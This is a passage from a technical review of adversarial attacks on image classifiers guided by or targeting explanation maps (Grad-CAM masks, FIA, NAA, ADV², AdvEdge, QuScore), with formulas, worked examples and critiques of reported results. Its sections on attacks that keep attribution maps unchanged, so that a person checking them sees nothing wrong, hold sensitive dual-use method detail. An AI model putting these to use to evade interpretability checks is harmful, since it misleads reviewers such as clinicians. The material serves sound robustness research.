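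Some attacks use the surrogate's explanation map to decide where to search. Others never query the target and instead include the surrogate's explanation in the loss they optimise.

### How well do two models' maps agree?

In *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Xiang, Liu and colleagues claim that the maps of different models "overlap greatly" when the same method produces them. Their supporting figure shows Grad-CAM maps from VGG16, VGG19, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) makes a similar claim about VGG19, Inception-V3 and DenseNet121, and illustrates it with three images. All five networks are convolutional, so these figures provide no evidence about other architectures.

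Xiang and colleagues report no overlap score. One could threshold both maps and calculate their intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area, but the result would need to be compared with the IoU expected from unrelated regions. If each map marked 30% of the picture and the two regions were unrelated, they would share about 9% of the picture and cover 51% between them, for an IoU of 0.18. If both regions always fell within the central half of the picture, where photographers usually put the subject, the IoU would be about 0.43 even if the regions were otherwise unrelated.

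Xiang and colleagues ran an indirect test. They attacked Inception-V3 with a random search that turns pixels white, and confined the search to the region marked by VGG16's map, to everything outside that region, or to randomly selected regions. The table shows the average number of queries and the success rate for each region.

| Region searched | Animals | Vehicles | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
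| Marked by VGG16's map | 639, 85.65% | 681, 92.15% | 998, 83.33% |
| Everything else | 839, 61.30% | 917, 69.61% | 1,096, 55.13% |
| Random 20% | 859, 81.30% | 829, 87.15% | 1,203, 78.20% |
| Random 80% | 822, 82.17% | 814, 88.24% | 1,105, 75.64% |

The attack did best in the marked region throughout, so VGG16's map contains information about Inception-V3. The difference is clearest on the animal pictures where the attack could succeed both inside and outside the marked region, which took 412 queries inside and 783 outside. But the attack succeeded nearly as often in a random region. With 40% of the picture chosen at random, the success rate on traffic signs was 82.05%, probably one sign fewer than with the map, since the percentages fit a set of 78 signs.

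The test also lacks a comparison with a fixed region in the middle of the picture. Without one, it's hard to tell whether the map helps because the two models use the same features or because it finds the object.

Two models whose explanation maps agree on the original photograph may still disagree on the altered one. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023) reports that the maps of adversarial images differ between the surrogate and the target, and links this to poor transfer. In a targeted attack, the maps may differ because the image contains no real object of the target class for the models to focus on. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) gives the example of a picture without a marmoset that was altered on VGG16 to get the label "marmoset". Other models relied on very different regions for that label. The paper's attack therefore plants the target class in every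 region that another model might use.

The evidence on other architectures, small training sets and adversarial training is even less direct, because it comes from how well attacks worked rather than from comparing maps.

### A mask and a head start

The untargeted attack by Xiang and colleagues assumes a target that returns only its top label and that label's probability. The attack uses VGG16 as its surrogate.

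1. The attacker computes VGG16's Grad-CAM map for the correct class and enlarges it to the size of the picture.
2. Every pixel whose map value is at least the map's mean goes into a mask M, which is 1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere.
3. The attacker takes up to five small steps that raise the surrogate's loss J, changing only pixels inside the mask, and queries the target after each step:

   x ← clip(x + ε · sign(∇J(x)) ⊙ M).

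4. If the target still gives the correct label, the attacker continues from the altered picture with a query-based attack, again only inside the mask.

Xiang and colleagues tried two attacks for the last step. One estimates the gradient by nudging groups of 20 pixel values up and down and comparing the target's scores. The other, the random search, makes 50 copies of the picture in each round, turns different pixels white in each copy, and combines the changes from the 30 copies with the lowest scores for the correct class.

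They tested the attack on 410 pictures collected through Google. The table gives the average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets.

| Target and search method | Whole picture | Mask only | Mask and surrogate-made start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, gradient estimation | 35,770 (100%) | 19,124 (98.04%) | 8,377 (99.51%) |
| ResNet-50, random search | 452 (97.80%) | 405 (97.80%) | 223 (97.80%) |
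| Inception-V3, gradient estimation | 65,189 (99.27%) | 18,186 (99.02%) | 12,627 (99.76%) |
| Inception-V3, random search | 895 (83.66%) | 716 (86.83%) | 280 (92.68%) |

### What the mask contributes

With gradient estimation, the mask alone cut the number of queries by 47% on ResNet-50 and 72% on Inception-V3. With random search, it cut them by only 10% and 20%.

Gradient estimation benefits more because the number of queries it needs depends on the number of pixels. One pass over the 150,528 values of a ResNet-50 input in groups of 20 takes about 15,054 queries. Xiang and colleagues show an example that took 45,170 queries without the mask, which fits three passes. It took 17,745 queries with the mask, which fits four passes of about 4,435 queries each, and 4,440 with the surrogate-made start as well, which fits one. The mask therefore reduced the queries per pass by about 70% in this example,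 though the attack needed one more pass.

Any mask of that size, even a random one, would need equally few queries per pass. A random mask would probably need more passes, but Xiang and colleagues tested random regions only with random search. The 47% and 72% therefore include a saving that doesn't depend on the explanation. Random search is a fairer test of the map's value, because each round takes the same number of queries whatever the size of the mask.

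The comparison with an earlier attack casts further doubt on how much the explanation matters. That attack gets its mask from a segmentation model, which separates the foreground from the background and doesn't explain any classifier's decision. With random search, it needed 376 queries on ResNet-50 and 678 on Inception-V3, slightly fewer than the 405 and 716 with the Grad-CAM mask. The explanation may therefore be little more than a cheap way to find the object. (It is indeed cheaper, since training a segmentation model requires labels for individual pixels.)

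In three of the four comparisons, adding the surrogate-made start to the masked attack cut queries by a larger percentage than adding the mask had. On ResNet-50 with random search, the mask saved 47 queries and the start another 182. However, Xiang and colleagues never tested the start without the mask. An unmasked start could change every pixel, so it might fool the target more often, and the mask might then add very little. The same uncertainty applies to the surrogate-made candidates of Abdukhamidov and colleagues.

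The start can also make the picture look worse. Xiang and colleagues set no common perturbation budget and measured visible distortion with MAD, a score where lower is better. On Inception-V3 with gradient estimation, MAD rose from 6.68 with the mask alone to 29.18 with the start added. They attribute the rise to the models' different input sizes, since the attacker shrinks the picture to fit VGG16 and then enlarges it for Inception-V3. Resizing an unaltered picture this way gives a MAD of 8.52. The drop from 18,186 to 12,627 queries is therefore between attacks with different levels of visible distortion.

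### When the surrogate is a poor classifier

An attacker may have little data to train a surrogate on. Xiang and colleagues tested this case by attacking a VGG19 that classified pictures as dogs or cats with 92.2% accuracy. They trained VGG16 surrogates on different numbers of pictures. An unguided random search over the whole picture took 445 queries and succeeded on 99 of 100 test pictures.

| Training pictures per class | Surrogate's accuracy | Queries | Success rate |
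|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.4% | 426 | 79% |
| 100 | 77.2% | 204 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 86.4% | 106 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 88.6% | 71 | 100% |

The worst surrogate was hardly better than chance, and using it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points compared with using no surrogate. With 100 pictures per class, the surrogate already cut the number of queries by more than half.

This is a rather easy test of a borrowed explanation. The two networks belong to the same family, and the target kept VGG19's existing convolutional layers and trained only new layers on top. The surrogates probably did the same, in which case they already had good visual features and the shortage of data affected only the last few layers. The test also combines a worse mask with a worse start, so it doesn't show which lowered the success rate.

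### Explanations inside the loss

A pure transfer-based attack can't use queries to correct a bad starting point. It usually works by raising the surrogate's classification loss, and the resulting adversarial example often exploits quirks of the surrogate. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) call this overfitting in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*. To reduce it, they use an explanation to steer the attack towards features that other architectures are also likely to use.

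Their attention-guided attack computes an attribution map H, which these papers call an attention map, from the surrogate's internal features. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) describes its aim as making the adversarial image's map as different as possible from the original's. In outline, the attacker maximises

J(x′, y) + λ · D(H(x′), H(x)),

where J is the surrogate's classification loss for the correct label y, D measures the difference between the maps, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The altered picture x′ should therefore get a wrong label and also shift the surrogate's reliance away from the object. This would be a poor choice against someone who checks the map for signs of tampering, since the attack deliberately changes it.

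Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, use the explanation to weight the surrogate's internal features instead. Their attack, FIA, takes a middle layer and writes aⱼ(x′) for the value of feature j there. It then minimises

Σ wⱼaⱼ(x′),

keeping the change to each pixel within 16 of the 256 brightness levels. The weight wⱼ is positive if the feature supports the correct label and negative if it counts against it. Minimising the sum therefore weakens the supporting features and strengthens the opposing ones.

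Wang, Guo and colleagues weight each feature by the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to that feature. They found these gradients noisy, so they average them over 30 copies of the original picture, each with a random 30% of its pixels deleted (10% when attacking a defended model). They expect the effect of a real object part to survive the deletions, while the effect of a feature peculiar to the surrogate fluctuates and cancels out.

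Suppose the original picture gives a gradient of 2 for a feature that responds to cat ears and 4 for one that responds to a meaningless texture. In four copies with missing pixels, the ear feature has gradients of 2, 1, 3 and 2, and the texture feature has 4, −3, −4 and 3. The averages are 2 and 0. FIA uses the averages, so it would attack only the ear feature. An attack that used the original gradients would concentrate on the texture feature, which another model may ignore.

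### Neuron attribution

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, object that a gradient can be zero for an important feature. For example, a score might equal 2a until it reaches 1, then stay at 1 however large the feature a becomes. At a = 0.8 the gradient is zero, even though removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the path from 0 to 0.8 and multiplying the average by 0.8. The gradient is 2 over the first five eighths of the path and zero over the rest, so the average is 1.25 and the feature is assigned its full contribution of 1.

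Their attack, NAA, divides the score among the features of a middle layer in the same way. The exact calculation follows a path from a black picture to the original. At each point, it multiplies the effect of every pixel on a feature by the effect of that feature on the score. This can require nearly a million gradient computations per point, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the two effects are uncorrelated along the path. The contribution of feature j is then approximately

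vⱼ[aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(black)],

where vⱼ is the average gradient of the score with respect to the feature over 30 pictures along the path. One backward pass per picture gives these gradients for all the features at once. Zhang and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for most traditional networks, but they don't measure the correlation. If it isn't zero, the approximate contributions no longer have to add up to the score.

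NAA minimises the sum of these contributions for the altered picture, keeping the weights vⱼ fixed. Zhang and colleagues tried giving positive and negative contributions different weights, and emphasising large or small ones, but the plain sum worked best. The black picture's features don't depend on x′, so they add only a constant, and NAA in effect minimises

Σ vⱼaⱼ(x′).

NAA uses FIA's loss with different weights. FIA averages gradients over 30 copies of the picture with missing pixels, while NAA averages them over 30 darkened copies. Zhang and colleagues' objection about zero gradients applies less to FIA than to the gradient at the original picture, because FIA also computes its gradients on altered copies.

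Their experiments compare both attacks with two baselines, MIM and NRDM. MIM is the loss-gradient attack that EG-Booster also used as a baseline. NRDM pushes all the features of a middle layer away from their original values without weighting them. The surrogate is Inception-v3, and the numbers are success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
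|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 41.1 | 32.7 | 39.9 | 19.3 |
| NRDM | 61.3 | 50.8 | 53.9 | 18.7 |
| FIA | 83.2 | 71.6 | 79.1 | 50.8 |
| NAA | 85.0 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 62.7 |

Moving the attack to a middle layer alone helps against normally trained models, and weighting the features helps considerably more. All four attacks do much worse against the adversarially trained network than against the ordinary network of the same architecture. Adversarial training probably changes which features the network uses, though it could also make the same features harder to disturb.

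NAA's lead over FIA on the adversarially trained network may be smaller than it looks. Wang, Guo and colleagues reported 54.9% for FIA against that type of network, compared with 50.8% in this rerun. They recommend a lower deletion rate for defended targets, which may explain the difference, but the two papers also used different images.

### Do the attacks work because models share features?

All three papers say that transfer improves because the most important features are common to many models. FIA and NAA show examples in which both the surrogate's and the target's maps have moved off the object. We would expect this if that reason were correct, but a successful attack might move the target's map whatever features it disturbed.

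The experiments on FIA's design are more informative. Wang, Guo and colleagues compared a loss with no weights, one weighted by gradients from the original picture, and one weighted by the averaged gradients. The averaged version performed clearly best in every case. This supports the idea that stable features transfer better, but averaging over altered copies of the picture also improves attacks that use no explanation. An explanation may therefore work partly because it smooths the gradients.

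The choice of layer also matters, and middle layers worked best in both papers. The usual reason given is that early layers detect patterns too simple to affect the label much, while late layers are too specific to one model.

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the explanation. Against Inception-v4, FIA succeeded on 81.1% of pictures with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. MIM, which uses no explanation, reached the same rate with VGG-16. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that smaller networks of similar accuracy make better surrogates because it is easier with them to avoid solutions that work on only one model.

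### How these attacks compare today

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran many transfer-based attacks under the same conditions. Every attack in the table used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same 1,000 pictures, and could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. One target was a vision transformer, ViT, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to each other instead of relying on convolutions. The last column shows an adversarially trained network. All figures are percentage success rates.

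| Attack | Use of an explanation | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | None | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| FIA | Weights features | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| NAA | Weights features | 61.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 40.3 |
| MIG | Sets the direction of each step | 69.0 | 52.1 | 24.8 | 41.2 |
| BFA | Weights features | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 44.6 |
| BSR | None | 96.8 | 90.8 | 54.3 | 44.8 |
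| MEF | None | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS | None | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

FIA and NAA both had large advantages over plain MIM on Inception-v3. On ViT, NAA did only five percentage points better than MIM, and FIA did slightly worse, so FIA's weights seem to carry over poorly from a convolutional network to a transformer.

Some of that decline may come from the settings. NAA succeeded on only 84.7% of pictures on ResNet-50, where the attacker has full access, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 98.2% for a larger ResNet. An attack that often fails on its own surrogate may be using an unsuitable layer, which would also hurt its transfer. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about these implementations than about the best the two methods can do.

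In the adversarial training column, even the weakest attacks score about 40%, perhaps because the defended network misclassifies many of the original pictures. If so, FIA and NAA added almost nothing to the error rate, and OPS raised it by about 20 points.

Explanations can still help against transformers. *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2023) introduced MIG, which replaces the ordinary gradient with Integrated Gradients at each step. In the benchmark, MIG raised the success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 24.8%. BFA, which builds on FIA, did even better. It calculates its weights from images produced during the attack and tries to separate features that only the surrogate uses from those that other models also use.

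However, the strongest attacks in the table don't use explanations. OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed pictures and slightly perturbed inputs, fooled ViT 90.6% of the time. MEF looks for altered pictures that keep the surrogate's loss high even if they change a little more. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture before computing each gradient. Its inventors chose this transformation to make attribution maps agree better across models, but the attack never computes a map.

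The benchmark tests each method separately and uses one surrogate, so it doesn't show whether feature weights would improve OPS. An attacker could also combine the maps of several models. Xiang and colleagues suggest taking the union of several masks so that the search is less likely to miss a region the target uses. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) computes a Grad-CAM map on each of several surrogates.

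Plain transfer already works against vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public image-and-text models as surrogates, without explanations. Their two types of attack fooled six commercial systems at rates of 22% to 100%. There seems to be no comparable test of an explanation-guided attack on such systems. An explanation could help most where the success rate was lowest, since those attacks have the most room to improve.

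## Adversarial examples built to keep the explanation unchanged

The attention-guided transfer attacks move the attribution map off the object, which a person checking the map might notice. Other attacks change the predicted label while keeping the map close to the original image's map.

Such attacks matter most where a person can't judge the label by eye. Few people can tell from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous, so if the classifier labels a melanoma as harmless and the explanation map highlights the lesion as usual, the person checking the result sees nothing wrong.

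### The joint loss

Later work builds on ADV², an attack by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. It is a white-box attack, so the attacker has full access to both the classifier and its interpreter. To get the label "bus", the attacker looks for a picture x′ that minimises

−log p(x′) + λ‖g(x′) − m‖²

without changing any pixel by more than ε. Here p(x′) is the probability of "bus", g(x′) is the attribution map of x′, and m is the map that the attacker wants. The double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between the two maps.

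λ sets how much weight the map distance has in the loss. For example, one candidate picture might get "bus" with a probability of 0.9 and have a map distance of 0.5, while a second has a probability of 0.6 and a distance of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, their losses are 0.36 and 0.56, so the attacker prefers the first for its higher "bus" probability. With λ = 2, the losses are 1.11 and 0.71, so the attacker prefers the second for its smaller map distance.

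To hide the attack, an attacker sets m to the map of the original picture. The formula also works for any other map, and Zhang and colleagues claim that the attacker can choose both the label and the map freely.

ADV² minimises the loss by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the sign of the gradient and brings the picture back within the budget after each one. Ordinary PGD uses only the first term of the loss. Zhang and colleagues found it more efficient to run an ordinary attack for a fixed number of steps, such as 400, before adding the map term.

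The map term is hard to optimize for some interpreters because the attacker has to differentiate the map. If the map is the input gradient, this requires second derivatives. In a ReLU network the raw class score is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero within each piece and the map term gives the attacker no gradient to follow. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues replace the ReLU's step-function derivative with a smooth approximation during the backward pass.

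MASK, another interpreter, searches for a small part of the picture whose replacement with noise sharply lowers the class score. Because it finds its map by searching, MASK has no formula for the attack to differentiate. The attack instead alternates between updating an estimate of the map and updating the picture, and about every 50 steps it replaces the estimate with MASK's actual output.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ADV² succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with four different interpreters. Its average confidence in the wrong label was at least 0.98. Ordinary PGD succeeded every time, so keeping the explanation unchanged lowered the success rate by at most 4 percentage points.

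### Why one picture can meet both goals

*Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) points out that changing the predicted label usually conflicts with keeping the explanation unchanged, because the edits that affect the label most tend to fall on the most informative parts of the image, which the interpreter also highlights.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack works because an explanation only partially describes the classifier's behaviour, which they call the prediction-interpretation gap. To test this, they picked a random label and a random explanation map for each picture and looked for an altered picture that produced both. If labels and maps were tightly linked, most such pairs should be impossible to reach.

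A CAM map for ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 = 49 cells before software enlarges it, while the attacker can change 150,528 values in the image. Keeping those 49 cells roughly the same leaves the attacker a lot of freedom to change the label. An input-gradient map has one value per pixel, or 50,176 in all, so the attacker has many more values to match. This may be why ADV² improved on ordinary PGD least with that interpreter.

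With CAM, matching the map can even help the attack. The score of a class in a CAM network is the average of that class's map, apart from a constant. Suppose the "cat" map of the original picture has four cells, (9, 3, 0, 0), which gives "cat" a score of 3. After the attack, the interpreter explains the new label, so the attacker wants the "bus" map to be (9, 3, 0, 0). Once it is, "bus" also scores 3, and it beats "cat" as soon as the "cat" score falls below 3. (This holds for raw maps. If the software first rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, a weak "bus" map of the right shape would match just as well.)

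*Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* handles the conflict by changing the loss to

max(L_class, δ) + λL_map.

While the classification loss L_class is above the threshold δ, the optimiser lowers both terms. Below δ, the first term is constant and has no gradient, so the optimiser lowers only the map term. This avoids using the budget to increase confidence in a label that is already wrong. The attack is also universal, meaning it looks for a single perturbation that works on many pictures.

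### AdvEdge: putting the changes on edges

AdvEdge, by Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted*, keeps the joint loss but changes where the noise goes. The attacker runs a Sobel filter over the picture, which measures how sharply brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel. The result is a weight E that is large along the cat's outline and close to zero on a plain wall. Each step then becomes

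x′ ← clip(x′ − αE ⊙ sign(∇L)),

where L is the joint loss and α the step size. A variant, AdvEdge+, replaces the weights with a yes-or-no rule, so that pixels with an edge weight above 0.1 take the full step and all others stay as they are.

AdvEdge only slows down changes away from edges, so they can still reach the full limit, while AdvEdge+ rules them out. Abdukhamidov and colleagues use 300 steps of one brightness level each and a limit of about eight levels. Under AdvEdge, a pixel on a nearly plain wall with a weight of 0.05 moves by a twentieth of a level per step. If the gradient keeps its sign, 300 steps could move the pixel 15 levels, more than enough to reach the limit.

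Abdukhamidov and colleagues say that the attack changes only edges inside the region marked by the attribution map, but the update they print uses every edge in the image. The update restricted to edges in that region appears in their later black-box paper.

Restricting the noise did not make the attack less successful. The PGD versions of AdvEdge, AdvEdge+ and ADV² succeeded on all 1,000 pictures, with both classifiers and all four interpreters. With CAM on ResNet-50, the average confidence in the wrong label was 0.55 for ADV² and AdvEdge and 0.56 for AdvEdge+. Zhang and colleagues had reported 1.0 for ADV² with the same classifier and interpreter, but they allowed up to 1,000 steps instead of 300, which may account for the difference.

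The claimed benefits of using edges are less noise and closer maps. A journal version, *Hardening Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, extends the tests to four classifier architectures and three defences.

### QuScore: the black-box version

AdvEdge needs gradients from both the classifier and the interpreter. QuScore, the genetic attack by Abdukhamidov and colleagues, gets these gradients from a surrogate model because the target returns only scores.

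1. On the surrogate, the attacker runs AdvEdge to make five adversarial versions of the picture. No pixel changes by more than 8 of the 256 brightness levels.
2. The attacker sends all five to the target. If the target mislabels any of them, the attack is over.
3. Otherwise, the attacker picks two of the five at random and compares their fitness, which is −log of the probability the target gives to the correct label. The one with the higher fitness is the winner and the other is the loser.
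4. The attacker combines the two into a child (crossover). Each value in the child's perturbation comes from the winner with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise from the loser.
5. Each value in the child's perturbation then changes sign with a probability of 0.0001 (mutation).
6. The attacker sends the child to the target. If the target mislabels it, the attack is over. If not, the child replaces the loser, even if it is worse, and the attacker returns to step 3.

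Each round uses one query because the attacker already knows the scores of the other candidates. The attack stops after 50,000 queries if it has not succeeded. Crossover has no effect unless the five starting examples differ, but the paper does not explain how they come to differ.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues published short versions of the full paper in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 version, *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, covers only CAM and two classifiers. Its query counts are identical to those in the full paper, so it is not a separate confirmation. Both 2023 papers describe black-box attacks on classifiers with interpreters as unexplored, although Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) had already moved beyond the white-box setting in *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*.

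### One round on eight pixel values

Suppose the target scores the original picture 0.81 for "tiger cat". None of the five starting examples changes the label, and the attacker draws two of them. One lowers the "tiger cat" score to 0.46, for a fitness of 0.78. The other lowers it to 0.60, for a fitness of 0.51, so it is the loser. The table shows eight of their perturbation values, in brightness levels. Values 3 and 6 belong to pixels away from any edge.

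| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | +8 | −8 | 0 | +4 | +8 | 0 | −8 | −6 |
| Loser | −8 | −8 | 0 | +8 | +5 | 0 | +8 | −8 |
| Child takes the value from | Winner | Winner | Winner | Loser | Winner | Winner | Winner | Loser |
| Child | +8 | −8 | 0 | +8 | +8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Child after mutation | +8 | −8 | 0 | +8 | −8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

Mutation has flipped the fifth value. With only eight values, that would happen about once in 1,250 children. The attacker adds the child's perturbation to the original picture and sends the result to the target. If "tiger cat" now scores 0.44 and is still the top label, the child replaces the loser and the next round begins. If a later child gets 0.33 for "tiger cat" and 0.41 for "lynx", the attack stops.

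### What the search can change

The two zeros in the table stay at zero. Crossover can only copy a value from one of the parents, and flipping the sign of zero does nothing. The search therefore can't touch a pixel that all five starting examples left alone, and at every other pixel it can only choose among the five starting values and their opposites. In this way the child inherits the location of the noise from AdvEdge. (One formula in the paper suggests instead that every change is exactly −8 or +8. If so, there are no zeros to inherit, and the noise may not be confined to edges at all.)

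The five candidates also become alike quickly, because each round overwrites most of the loser with the winner's values. If every candidate were equally likely to win, the average number of differences between two candidates would fall by about 7% per round, leaving less than 3% of the original differences after 50 rounds. From then on, the search relies almost entirely on mutation, which flips about 15 of the 150,528 values in each child. If the attack on a picture doesn't succeed in the first few dozen rounds, it can therefore take a very long time.

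### The search does not check the map

The fitness function contains only the target's score for the correct label. It has no term for the attribution map, which the attacker can't calculate without access to the target's interpreter. Any similarity between the maps must come from the starting examples, whose maps AdvEdge matched on the surrogate. That similarity has to persist when the examples are transferred to the target and when the search changes them.

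Crossover can destroy the match. Suppose the change in one cell of the map is the sum of the changes to two pixels. The first parent changes the pixels by (+8, −8) and the second by (−8, +8), so neither affects the cell. A child that takes its first value from the first parent and its second value from the second parent has (+8, +8), which raises the cell by 16. If this child also lowers the "tiger cat" score, the search will count it as an improvement.

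Abdukhamidov and colleagues argue that pairing a winner with a loser helps keep the noise in the region that the interpreter marks as important. They say that breeding from the two best candidates, as ordinary genetic algorithms tend to do, produces examples that are easier to detect. But the loser is the candidate that did worse on the target's scores, which is no reason to expect its map to be better. The pairing is also a standard part of the microbial genetic algorithm. The paper includes no experiment that changes only the pairing.

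They do measure the maps after the attack and report median IoU scores above 0.8. But the query counts show that for many images the genetic search never ran.

### How often QuScore works

Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images from each of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The target models had classified all of them correctly with confidence above 60%. The table gives the ImageNet results, with each success rate followed by the average query count. The last column shows the average confidence after the attack, for CAM and the input gradient.

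| Surrogate and target | CAM | Input gradient | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Inception-V3 | 95%, 438 | 95%, 480 | 0.46, 0.45 |
| ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 | 99%, 210 | 100%, 232 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| ResNet-50, VGG-19 | 100%, 180 | 100%, 180 | 0.41, 0.42 |
| DenseNet-169, Inception-V3 | 95%, 363 | 95%, 372 | 0.42, 0.43 |
| DenseNet-169, ResNet-50 | 100%, 189 | 100%, 189 | 0.55, 0.54 |
| DenseNet-169, VGG-19 | 100%, 158 | 100%, 161 | 0.44, 0.43 |

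The attack always succeeded on the two CIFAR datasets, using an average of 53 to 170 queries. The paper's headline figure of 150 queries is the average over all three datasets, and the average for ImageNet alone is about 263.

The median number of queries was five, the size of the starting population. So in at least half of the reported cases, one of the examples made on the surrogate seems to have fooled the target straight away. The remaining pictures raise the averages, and must have needed at least 310 to 955 queries each on average, depending on the pair of models. For the typical picture, QuScore is a transfer-based attack with five attempts, and the genetic search only matters for harder pictures. The paper doesn't report how often the five starting examples succeed without the search, so the search's exact contribution is unknown.

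The averages also leave out failures. On Inception-V3, the attack failed on 5% of pictures. If each failure used all 50,000 queries, the failures would add 2,500 to the average, far more than the 363 to 480 reported. An attacker who can't tell in advance which pictures will fail would then use nearly 3,000 queries per picture on average, or could set a much lower query limit and accept more failures.

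Average confidence after the attack was between 0.41 and 0.58 across the three datasets, which Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Confidence is low because the fitness function pushes down the correct label without favouring any particular wrong one, and because the search stops at the first mislabelled child. An operator who sends low-confidence predictions to a person for review might catch many of these pictures, regardless of their maps. Rewarding confidence in the wrong label would help, but the search would then have to continue after the label has changed.

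They also acknowledge that QuScore needs more queries than attacks that ignore the map, but call the difference slight. For comparison, they cite 98 queries on VGG and 130 on Inception-V3. QuScore needed 1.6 to 1.8 times as many on VGG-19 and 2.8 to 3.7 times as many on Inception-V3. They attribute this to the smaller search space, since the noise must stay where it won't disturb the map.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues also tested examples that had fooled one target on other models, without any further search, and about 69% fooled the new model on average. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate and CAM as the interpreter, 81% of the ImageNet examples made for Inception-V3 also fooled VGG-19, but only 62% of those made for VGG-19 fooled Inception-V3. VGG-19 is easy to fool, so the search against it may stop before finding changes that would also fool a harder target.

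An attacker without access to the target's interpreter must also guess its type. The tests seem to assess examples built for CAM with CAM and those built for the input gradient with the input gradient, so they cover only the case where the attacker guesses correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that ADV² examples often fail to transfer between different types of interpreter, whereas Abdukhamidov and colleagues say that AdvEdge examples transfer in most cases.

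### Filtering the picture first

Abdukhamidov and colleagues also tested four filters that an operator might apply before classification. Random resizing and padding shifts the picture slightly, by a different amount each time. Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. JPEG compression discards fine detail. The ranges in the table cover both surrogates and both interpreters on ImageNet.

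| Filter | Inception-V3: success | Inception-V3: queries | VGG-19: success | VGG-19: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 363–480 | 100% | 158–180 |
| Resizing and padding | 82–87% | 101–249 | 92–95% | 77–152 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 96% | 442–515 | 99–100% | 114–168 |
| Median smoothing | 96–97% | 248–315 | 100% | 90–118 |
| JPEG compression | 81–86% | 324–455 | 95–99% | 133–164 |

Resizing and JPEG compression were the most effective defenses, but the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. On the CIFAR datasets, it succeeded at least 96% of the time regardless of the filter.

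Some of the query counts are misleading. The average is far lower with resizing and padding than with no filter, but the attack also fails more often, and if the average again leaves out failures, it covers only the easier pictures. The randomness may also help the attacker, because each query gives the target another chance to make a mistake. A picture that fools the target once might not do so again, and the paper doesn't report repeated trials.

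Median smoothing appears to have made the attack easier. On Inception-V3, the success rate rose slightly and the number of queries fell by roughly a third. Failed attacks can't explain the drop in queries, since fewer attacks failed. Perhaps smoothing removes detail that the classifier needs, which leaves the image closer to a wrong label before the attack begins. Abdukhamidov and colleagues describe median smoothing as effective because it required more queries than the previous filters, but in their results it required fewer than bit-depth reduction in every ImageNet comparison.

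### Attacking the explanation itself

Conversely, AttaXAI, an attack by Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, alters the explanation while keeping the prediction the same, like *eXIAA*. To do so, it queries the explanation itself.

AttaXAI works only if the attacker can get the target's explanation for each altered picture. QuScore doesn't need explanations, so it can be used against more services, but the attacker can't tell whether the explanation map still matches. With the same access as AttaXAI, a QuScore attacker could subtract λ times the map distance from each candidate's fitness, which would bring the joint loss back into the search. If every response already included a map, this would take no extra queries per candidate, though the search might need more rounds to meet both goals. QuScore's experiments don't include this version.

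### Whole classes and vision transformers

*Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) extends the attack from single pictures to a whole class. It aims to make the classifier mislabel pictures of that class, with normal-looking explanation maps, without affecting other classes. The paper reports an average success rate of 74% and an average confidence of 0.78. Its black-box test uses knowledge distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. If the teacher is the target, the student can serve as a surrogate, as in model extraction.

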